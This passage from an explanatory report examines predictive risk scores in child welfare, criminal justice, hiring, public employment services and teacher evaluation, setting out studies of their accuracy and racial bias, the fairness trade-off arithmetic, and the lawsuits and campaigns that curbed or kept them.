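Oregon replaced the score with Structured Decision Making, a questionnaire that workers fill in for each report. About two-thirds of American states use some version of it. Allegheny's review cites a Californian study in which 75% of the children whom a predictive model rated as riskiest later entered foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group picked by the questionnaire. Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers of Allegheny's tool, led that study. The agency also decides which children enter foster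 care, so a model that predicts this well may be predicting the agency's habits. Still, Oregon may have given up some accuracy. It published no figures with its announcement to show that the questionnaire would treat families more equally.

### Did Allegheny's score widen the racial gap?

The Carnegie Mellon team had compared what Allegheny's workers did with what would have happened if they had always followed the score. The county told them in April 2022 that they had used the wrong data and sent new files. Within days they had redone the work and published it as Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*. Their corrected figures give the share of reported children whom the county did investigate, or would have investigated:

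| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool, 2016 to 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The county called the research "hypothetical" because the tool had never made decisions alone. That is a fair objection to the last row, but the team also found that 32.5% of the Black children and 20.8% of the white children scored high enough to trigger a "mandatory" investigation, which was an actual county rule. The ACLU, using older data and a later version of the tool, found that the county's current rules would label 33% of Black households high-risk and 20% of other households.

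At first, the tool alone looked 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers. With the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, so the team withdrew its conclusion about which was better.

The county argues that its tool has reduced racial gaps, and studies by two outside teams support this claim. Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues compared neglect reports before and after the tool arrived, using abuse reports, which the tool is not used for, to account for other changes. Among the highest-scoring neglect reports, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) summarises the other study, which the county commissioned from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince at Stanford. They estimated that the gap in investigations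 had shrunk by 32%, though the summary does not mark this result as statistically significant. They compared 2015 and 2016 with a period that ran into the pandemic, and the county had changed other policies in between. The rate of cases opened after investigation fell by 20% for neglect reports but also by 18.4% for abuse reports, so the tool can't explain much of that drop.

These studies agree more than the public argument suggests. The score rates Black families as risky more often than workers do. Workers who see the score do not follow it closely, and the racial gap in their decisions has stayed the same or narrowed. The evidence therefore supports the tool as the county has used it so far, with frequent overrides, and would not apply to a county that made overrides harder.

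### How workers treat the number

A software fault in Allegheny's tool gave screeners some wrong scores in its first year, which provided a good test of whether workers simply obey the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the correct ones and found that their decisions matched the correct scores better. Screeners had evidently noticed from the rest of the file that some scores were wrong. The paper also found no sign that screeners overrode the tool more readily for one race than for the other in a way that would add to existing inequality.

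Overrides were common from the start. In an early study by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the "mandatory" investigations. *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, an AP investigation reprinted by WHYY, reports that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. But Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed screeners who did not know which facts went into the score, and some felt pressure to follow it. Some reran the tool with slightly different entries to find out how it worked.

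*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which has a similar tool. Caseworkers noticed very high or low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to a family's past, and they seldom changed a decision to match it. The study suggests that such a tool may do less harm or good than its critics and owners expect.

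### A randomised trial

Better evidence on whether a score helps children comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a trial with 4,681 children in Larimer, another Colorado county, from November 2020 to March 2022. Vaithianathan's centre built the tool. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports and decided which families to visit. When a family first came up, a computer randomly decided whether the team could see its scores. That decision still applied if someone reported the family again.

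Grimon and Mills then looked at hospital records from the whole state. They combined six kinds of visit that can be signs of abuse or neglect, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the team could see (p = 0.046, meaning that if the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 22). Injury admissions were 21% lower, but this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The share of children with the very worst records of harm was 60% lower. That result was statistically strong, but Grimon and Mills had not planned in advance to test it.

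The teams seem to have chosen better among all the families, without carrying out more investigations or visiting high-scoring families more often. Notes from their meetings suggest they chose better because, with each family's history summed up in one number, they spent more of the discussion on what had changed at home.

The findings on race are less certain. Only about 170 of the children were Black. Teams that could see the score investigated Black children about 13 percentage points less often, though this estimate is imprecise. Children from disadvantaged groups seemed to gain more than others, and Allegheny's 2023 summary lists the narrower gap in hospital visits as statistically significant. Grimon and Mills have since found an error in their test of this and now describe the differences as large but not statistically significant.

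The trial is good evidence that a score can protect children, so abolishing every such tool could leave some children less safe. It is weaker evidence for Allegheny's version. High scores in Larimer triggered no default decision, and when Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that forced investigations above a threshold, workers who saw the score and used their own judgement did better than the rule. Allegheny has such a rule, though supervisors can override it. Larimer is also mostly white and investigates 30% of reports, while Allegheny investigates closer to half. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead the programme that the research belongs to, though Grimon and Mills registered their design in advance.

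### Parents with disabilities

Allegheny's most serious legal trouble has come from one family's experience rather than from the statistics on race. In autumn 2021 Andrew and Lauren Hackney took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital, on their doctor's advice, because she was not eating and was dehydrated. She recovered, but the county took her into custody. Lauren Hackney has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and her husband has lasting effects from a stroke. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports their lawyer, Robin Frank, as saying that a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." According to the county's review, no caseworker sees the score after the decision to investigate. Either one of these accounts is wrong or the label reached the caseworker some other way. The parents cannot check,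 because the county doesn't tell families their scores. Larimer's managers planned to tell families theirs and called secrecy unethical.

The ACLU audit suggests that disability could affect a score. It found people in the county's data who matched on every fact the model used except whether the alleged perpetrator had a history with public mental-health or addiction services. That history raised the score by as many as 3 points. The data include this history only for people who use public services, so a parent's visits to a private therapist would not appear. Putnam-Hornstein told the ABA Journal that every child-welfare risk assessment she knows of includes parents' mental health and substance use.

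Her answer would be stronger if the data improved the predictions much, but when the ACLU retrained the model without them, it performed almost as well. The tool scored 0.739 with all its data, on the same 0.5-to-1 ranking measure that researchers applied to Epic's sepsis model. The score fell by less than 0.01 without the mental-health records, and to 0.737 without juvenile probation records. Among Black households, 27% had juvenile probation records, compared with 9% of other households. The county could therefore have removed the most contested data with little loss of accuracy by its own measure. Instead, the third version of the tool includes diagnoses of mental-health disorders.

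Frank filed a disability complaint with the US Justice Department and says that it opened an investigation in February 2023. The department would not comment. In spring 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit over the removal, according to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes needless removals of children. The suit names only people as defendants. NCCPR expects the trial to examine the score as well, but a jury could find that officials discriminated without addressing the software.

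### Models that never got going

New Zealand stopped an earlier model by the same lead developer before anyone used it on a family. Vaithianathan's team had shown that benefit records could identify newborns at high risk of abuse. The Ministry of Social Development then proposed to score about 60,000 babies born in 2015 and follow them without acting on the scores, to see whether the predictions came true. This is a sound way to test a model, but the state would have been watching children it believed to be in danger. The minister, Anne Tolley, refused, writing on the proposal that these were children and "not lab rats". The press learned of this in July 2015. Academics had also been critical, but Tolley's objection to the experiment stopped the model.

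Illinois used a different product, Rapid Safety Feedback, from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its technology partner. The Chicago Tribune reported in December 2017 that the tool had rated more than 4,100 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, but had failed to flag children who died. Caseworkers could not act on so many alarms. Beverly Walker, the head of the state's child-welfare agency, dropped the tool, saying it was not predicting the bad cases. California stopped exploring a statewide model in 2019 after examining its effect on racial equity, according to the AP investigation.

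Each agency's situation seems to explain more of these outcomes than the quality of its tool does. Oregon's department was about to hire its eighth child-welfare director in six years, an oversight board was watching it, and it had a replacement that other states already used. Its officials had little reason to defend an algorithm. In Allegheny, Erin Dalton, who directs the Department of Human Services, had helped pioneer the tool. The county had commissioned evaluations and an ethics review from the start, and had answered critics by sending them data and building new versions. It had no questionnaire to fall back on, because its screeners had used no scoring tool before 2016. It also advises other places that are considering such models, so it has a reputation to protect.

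The Allegheny County Department of Human Services page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the score as in use, and federal policy has moved in favour of such tools. In March 2026 the federal Administration for Children and Families published *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, which recommends predictive models to child-welfare agencies, and in May the government offered states $6 million to adopt them, StateScoop reported.

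### COMPAS and the argument over error rates

The best-known dispute over a risk score concerns COMPAS, which American courts and prisons use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its vendor, Northpointe (now Equivant), calculates a score from 1 to 10 from a person's criminal record and answers to a long questionnaire, which does not ask about race. Northpointe would not publish the calculation.

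Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at ProPublica obtained two years of risk scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. In *Machine Bias* (2016), they matched the scores with criminal records to see whom the police charged with a new crime within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
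|---|---|---|
| Charged with a new crime within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffenders whom the score rated low | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Flagged defendants who did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the middle two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high score. Northpointe's researchers replied two months later by stressing the last row. They argued that a judge could read the score the same way for everyone, because a flagged defendant had about the same chance of reoffending whatever their race.

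Both sides had the numbers right, with one exception. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Matias Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whom its own two-year cut-off should have removed, which raised the overall share of reoffenders from about 36% to 45%. Correcting this lowers the figures in the first and last rows but hardly changes the error rates.

### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

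Chouldechova, who also studied the Allegheny tool, showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that these measures are tied together by arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who will reoffend. Let PPV be the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then the false positive rate, FPR, is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

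In a group of N people, the score correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N. For each of them, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others, and multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the formula for the false positive rate. So if two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ.

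Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

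Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A. A court could equalise the rates of wrongful flags by flagging more people in group B, until 320 of the 800 who would not reoffend had a flag. Even if the score still caught 120 reoffenders there, only 120 of the 440 flagged people, or 27%, would reoffend, and judges would have to interpret a flag differently for each group. Alternatively, the court could raise the threshold for group A until the score wrongly flagged only 50 people, but it would then miss many more reoffenders in group A than in group B.

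Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. Their first condition, calibration, requires that among people with the same score, the same share reoffend in each group, and that this share matches the predicted risk. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who do not reoffend do too. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

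### What the result did for owners

These proofs gave owners a strong reply. If any useful score must have unequal error rates wherever base rates differ, then an audit like ProPublica's cannot by itself prove that the software is biased, and no repair can remove the gap without making the score mean different things for different groups. Replacing the score with a human judge would not solve the problem, because the same arithmetic applies to judges' decisions.

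The proofs do not settle which measure a court should use, though, and equally reliable flags across races are little help to somebody who spends a month in jail because of a false positive. The proofs also take the base rates as given. In Broward the base rate counted new charges, so some of the difference between 51% and 39% may reflect where police patrol. Nor do the proofs justify a gap in error rates of any particular size. The gap shrinks if the predictions improve, and it matters less if a flag leads to a reminder phone call instead of jail. Opponents of the scores concluded from the same arithmetic that a tool that cannot be fair in both senses should not help decide who goes to jail.

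Critics also attacked the score's usefulness. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time in the Broward data. People recruited online who were given seven facts about each defendant did about as well, and so did a simple formula that used only age and the number of past convictions. In later experiments by other researchers, people did worse than algorithms when they weren't told after each guess whether they were right, which is closer to a judge's situation. The simple formula's result is more awkward for Northpointe, because a court could publish the formula and let defendants check it.

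A court case did not stop COMPAS either. A Wisconsin judge saw Eric Loomis's score before sentencing him to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that he could not contest a secret calculation. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could keep considering the score, as long as it did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. Secrecy had helped the plaintiffs who challenged SyRI, but Loomis's sentencing judge said he would have given the same sentence without the score, and the court treated it as one piece of advice among several.

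### Pretrial scores and the bail vote

Pretrial scores estimate whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a crime before trial. Many American reformers once favoured them as a replacement for money bail, which keeps poor defendants in jail because they cannot pay. The most widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment, came from a foundation set up by the investor John Arnold and his wife Laura. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record, and anyone can look up the points.

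New Jersey adopted the Public Safety Assessment in January 2017, when the state almost abolished money bail. The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. The change in bail law probably caused much of the fall, and nobody can separate out the score's effect. In Kentucky, where a 2011 law made judges consider a score, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Megan Stevenson, 2018) found only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that showing one judge the Public Safety Assessment made little difference to the judge's decisions.

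In July 2018 more than 100 civil-rights organisations signed a statement against pretrial scores. A year later 27 researchers warned in an open letter that the scores rest on biased arrest data and that violence before trial is too rare to predict well. Three of those researchers wrote in the New York Times that 92% of the people the Public Safety Assessment had flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent crime. As with Epic's sepsis alerts, the share of false alarms is high largely because the event being predicted is rare.

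The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had promoted risk scores for years, turned against them in February 2020. In 2017 it had graded the states partly on how many of their residents lived where courts used a score. Now it said that the scores could have no part in a fair pretrial system, because the data behind them reflect racial inequality that no adjustment can remove. This was a victory for the campaign, but the courts that used the scores could ignore the institute's advice.

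The same year, California voters rejected SB 10, a state law of August 2018 that would have ended money bail and made courts sort defendants into low, medium and high risk with the help of a score. The bail industry, which would have lost its business, had collected enough signatures to force a referendum before the law took effect. Human Rights Watch also opposed the law, but because it expected scores and wider powers of detention to keep as many people in jail as bail had. In November 2020, 56% voted against the law. Voters could not reject the scores and still end money bail, so the result is weak evidence of what Californians think of algorithms.

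Risk scores survived California's referendum. The legislature had already spent $75 million on pilot projects that gave scores to judges in 17 county courts, and in 2021 it funded pretrial services across the state. A separate 2019 law requires the state's pretrial agencies to test any score they use for accuracy and bias and to publish information about it. The referendum kept money bail and prevented a statewide duty to use scores, but counties could still use them under the 2019 law, which in effect tries to repair them.

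New Jersey's judges still receive the Public Safety Assessment, and courts in Kentucky, Arizona and many counties elsewhere also adopted it. Illinois came closer to the position the Pretrial Justice Institute later took. In September 2023 it became the first state to abolish money bail completely, and its law lets judges consider a risk score but forbids them to detain anyone on the score alone.

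## What have campaigns against hiring tools achieved?

People who apply for jobs online and are rejected by email usually cannot tell whether a recruiter or a program turned them down, whereas Eric Loomis could dispute his COMPAS score because the judge discussed it in court. Surveys suggest that more than 80% of American employers use AI in hiring. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that applicants have brought few lawsuits, partly because many don't know when an employer uses such software.

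Discrimination by hiring software becomes visible only when somebody compares results, and applicants see only their own. In 2020 one person got around this by applying twice to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, with identical details except for the date of birth. The company rejected the application with the earlier birth date and offered an interview in response to the other. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, sued, alleging that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing but in 2023 agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants. The test worked because the software applied a fixed rule to one field. Two applications will rarely reveal a tool that ranks older people only a little lower.

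Campaigners also have to decide whether to target employers or the vendors that supply them. Workday, a vendor of personnel software, says that more than 11,500 organisations use its products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If one employer turns off a screening feature, applicants will still face it at others. A change by the vendor would reach all its customers, but the vendor can respond that it does not do the hiring.

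### Amazon drops its résumé screener

Amazon's is the best-known case of a company abandoning a hiring tool, and it happened without a campaign. In October 2018 Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters, citing five people familiar with the project, reported that Amazon had spent several years building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh began the work in 2014. It built about 500 models for particular jobs and places, each of which learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

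By 2015 Amazon's team had noticed that the software treated women unfairly when it rated candidates for technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on men's résumés. Engineers made the models ignore particular terms but could not rule out that the models would sort people by sex in other ways. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

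Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at the software's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Amazon certainly abandoned the tool, but this was a shutdown only if recruiters had been using it, as the sources said. The report gave no figures for the gap between men's and women's ratings and did not identify anyone who had lost a job because of the tool. It also does not prove that Amazon stopped because of bias. The sources said that the models often recommended unqualified people almost at random, which would have been reason enough to stop.

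Mixed motives like these are common. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed why organisations stop building or using AI systems and identified six kinds of reason, including ethical concerns, technical difficulty, cost and changing priorities. Outsiders saw none of Amazon's reasoning until more than a year after the project ended, and rejected applicants got no redress. Amazon kept a much reduced version of the software to remove duplicate profiles, and one of the sources said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, with more attention to diversity.

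### HireVue gives up faces and keeps voices

HireVue sells software for video interviews, in which applicants answer set questions on camera and an algorithm scores the recording. In October 2019 Drew Harwell reported in the Washington Post that facial movements could make up 29% of a person's score, and the rest came from their words and the sound of their voice. The company had more than 700 corporate customers, according to LexBlog.

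On 6 November 2019 EPIC filed a complaint, *In re HireVue*, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC alleged that HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition, judged people by a secret formula and failed to meet basic standards for AI. It asked the FTC to halt the use of the technology and make HireVue disclose more about its algorithms. This route avoided the usual obstacles for applicants, because EPIC did not need a client whom the software had rejected and could challenge the vendor's own public statements. But the FTC does not have to act on a complaint, and it had announced no action against HireVue by the time the company changed its product.

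HireVue announced on 12 January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. EPIC (2021) quoted the company's explanation that, given the public outcry, the technology "wasn't worth the concern". According to the Society for Human Resource Management's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, the company also said it had dropped the feature in March 2020 because internal research showed that its language analysis had improved and that analysing faces no longer added much.

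HireVue's claim that the analysis added little is hard to reconcile with the feature's 29% share of the score, but both could be true. A component can count for a lot in a score without making it more accurate if it repeats what the applicant's words already show. HireVue removed the feature four months after the complaint, and a feature that adds little is easy to give up when it attracts bad publicity. The research and the campaign probably both influenced the decision, but HireVue's account isn't enough to separate their effects.

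When HireVue announced that it had removed facial analysis, it also released an audit it had commissioned from ORCAA, the consulting firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Its press release quoted the audit's finding that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), the company's post on the announcement, presented the audit and the removal as evidence of leadership in responsible AI. ORCAA had examined only one assessment, for early-career candidates. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the report, objected that it did not support the broad claim because it had not examined the facial analysis, which had drawn most of the criticism. Readers of the report also had to agree not to share it.

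HireVue changed its tool rather than withdrawing it, and went on analysing speech, intonation and behaviour. Speech may be no safer a basis for judging people. In March 2025 the ACLU of Colorado filed a complaint for a Deaf Indigenous woman who was turned down for a promotion at the software company Intuit after a HireVue interview. She had asked for human captioning but not received it. The ACLU argued that automated speech recognition works worse for Deaf speakers and people with accents. HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI assessment in that interview. If that is true, the candidate had no way to find out before she complained.

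### Mobley v. Workday: who is the employer?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without getting any of them. One rejection arrived at 12:55 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers that had rejected him.

American discrimination law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies. Workday argued that a software vendor is none of these. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in January 2024 because it had not shown how the law applied to the company, but she let Mobley rewrite it. She then ruled, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), that Workday was not an employment agency, because such agencies find workers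 for employers. But it could be an agent if its customers had given it the job of rejecting applicants or passing them on to an interview.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sold employers a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them what it did. The lawyer accepted that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. On Workday's reading of the law, then, nobody would be liable. Lin held that Congress had closed this gap by including agents in its definition of an employer, and that it made no difference whether the agent was a person or a program.

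So far the court has held only that Workday can be liable if the plaintiffs' allegations are true, though Pi and colleagues write that it ultimately rejected the company's defence. Judge Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. The remaining claim is disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others, whatever anyone intended.

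### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which people over 40 who applied through Workday since September 2020 can choose to join. Workday objected that employers use its tools differently and that applicants have different qualifications. Lin answered that the central question, whether the system disadvantages older applicants, is the same for everybody, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). This stage requires little more than plausible allegations, and its only consequence is that the court sends notices to people who might join. Workday said in its filings that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected in the period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025).

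Two months later Lin added applicants scored or ranked by HiredScore, a screening product that Workday had bought (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.). In 2026 Workday lost more arguments about the scope of the law. Lin ruled in March that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let claims under California law proceed for people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that the software made its decisions at Workday's headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the tools can detect illness through signs such as gaps in employment.

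The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. In January 2026 Lin questioned whether their lawyers could handle a class action and said they seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June a federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own tests for bias. In Idaho, the state's trade-secret claim had helped to show that people could not contest their budgets, but Mobley's claim is about unequal results, so withheld documents make it harder to prove.

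The rejections alone do little to prove discrimination. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites the plaintiffs' figures for 2024 of more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had the same chance, about one in 3,000 people who sent 100 would receive no offer. That would still be many people among millions of applicants, and real chances vary widely.

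In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of them. It also said the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data did not include it, and had declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

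Workday's most interesting argument is that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But the plaintiffs joined the suit because employers had turned them down, so one would expect many rejections in both groups. The comparison would be strong evidence if it covered all applicants, because the second group would then show what happens without the feature. The missing age data are a problem for both sides, because without them nobody can calculate whether the tools pass older people less often.

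Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. After almost four years, no court has decided whether the software discriminates, and the lawsuit has not stopped employers from using it. The case has established that a vendor can be made to defend its tool in court. The lawyers at Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* said employers should check how the products they buy work and negotiate audit rights with the vendor.

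In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that lets people see and correct the files that companies keep on them for lenders and employers. They allege that Eightfold, which ranks candidates by their likelihood of success, compiled reports on them from outside sources without their knowledge or consent. Eightfold disputes the claims. If the law applies, applicants would not have to show that a score was biased, only that they had no chance to see or challenge it.

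### New York's audits

New York City passed a law to try to produce the missing evidence. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

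The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.7. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so they would not help Mobley with two of his claims. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several of the vendor's customers, which can hide a problem at any one of them.

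The city's rules for applying the law narrowed it further. The rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrides a person's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law, because an employer with no report may use no such tool or may have decided that the law does not cover the one it uses.

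Enforcement has been weak too. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. The system relies on applicants to complain, and few will, for the same reasons that few sue. The law has led some employers, mostly willing ones, to publish figures, but there is little sign that it has made anyone give up a tool.

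### Job centres in Poland and Austria

Public employment offices use similar software, but their critics can rely on records laws and constitutional limits on the state. Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. Software scored each person using data such as age, sex, education and disability, along with answers from an interview, and placed them in one of three groups. Those in the third group, about a third of the total, were eligible for far fewer kinds of help. They could not appeal the result.

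The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, asked the labour ministry for the scoring rules and went to court when the ministry refused. The ministry had presented the profile as a way to tailor support, with a person in charge. Panoptykon's 2015 study of the system, by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, found that officials could change the computer's choice but did so in fewer than one case in 100. This suggests that the computer usually decided in practice, though officials may mostly have agreed with it.

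The country's Supreme Audit Office also criticised the profiling, and many job centres did not find it useful. The human rights commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018 that only an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation, could determine which personal data the state used for profiling. As with SyRI, the court did not have to decide whether the scores were accurate. The government could have passed such a law, but with its own auditors and staff against the system, it ended profiling in 2019.

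Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced its system in 2018. It meant to sort job seekers by their chance of finding work and give most of its training to the middle group. People with a good chance would need less help, and for those with a poor chance the AMS considered expensive courses a bad investment. Unlike the Polish ministry, it let the developers publish a version of the calculation. The chance of finding work was

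p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where x was a sum of weights for the person's characteristics. Being a woman subtracted 0.14, being 50 or over subtracted 0.70, and having a health impairment subtracted 0.67. Caring responsibilities subtracted 0.15, but only for women. Take a man under 30 for whom x is 0, which gives a chance of 50%. A woman with the same record who looks after children would get x = −0.29, or 43%. The same man at 50 would get 33%.

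Critics objected to the published numbers, and epicenter.works, an Austrian digital-rights group, campaigned against the system. Johannes Kopf, who ran the AMS, replied that the model described discrimination in the labour market but did not cause it, and that women would receive more than their share of support because many would fall in the middle group. He had a point, since a lower score could bring more help. But it could also put an older woman with a health problem in the bottom group, where she would lose training that might have narrowed the labour-market gap behind her low score.

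In August 2020 the data protection authority forbade the AMS to use the system from January 2021, ruling that no law gave the AMS sufficient authority for such profiling. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, but the authority appealed, and in December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back. The lower court was to examine whether the score in effect made the decision, even if an adviser formally had the last word, because European data-protection law restricts decisions made that way. Evidence like Poland's figures on how rarely officials changed a profile would be relevant to that question. The Austrian campaign thus stopped the planned national launch through a regulator's order, though the courts had not yet settled whether the order was lawful.

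### Houston's teachers and the secret rating

Teachers in Houston knew that a formula rated them, because the school district used the ratings for bonuses and later for appraisals and dismissals. The formula, EVAAS, is sold by the software company SAS. It compares pupils' progress in test scores with the progress it predicts and credits the difference to the teacher. The district also set targets for how many low-rated teachers should leave. In 2014 the Houston Federation of Teachers and several teachers sued the district.

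The teachers challenged the ratings on several grounds, most of which failed. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled in May 2017 that the Constitution allows a public employer to use an imprecise measure, so doubts about whether EVAAS measured good teaching did not make its use unconstitutional. But he let the due process claim go to trial because SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce a rating. Pi and colleagues note that this secrecy had at first kept teachers from reviewing the model.

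Smith's reasoning relied on how the model estimates all the teachers' ratings together. A mistake in one teacher's data can therefore affect another's rating. The district would not correct an individual error once the ratings were calculated, because that would mean rerunning the whole analysis and changing other teachers' results. As a result, a teacher facing dismissal could not confirm that her rating was right without the data behind everyone's. Smith wrote that a court could overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact.

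The parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to use EVAAS ratings to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees. It no longer had the software, because its board had split 3–3 in June 2016 on whether to renew the contract with SAS. The settlement did not bind other districts, and SAS kept selling EVAAS elsewhere.

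## Why were some systems withdrawn within days?

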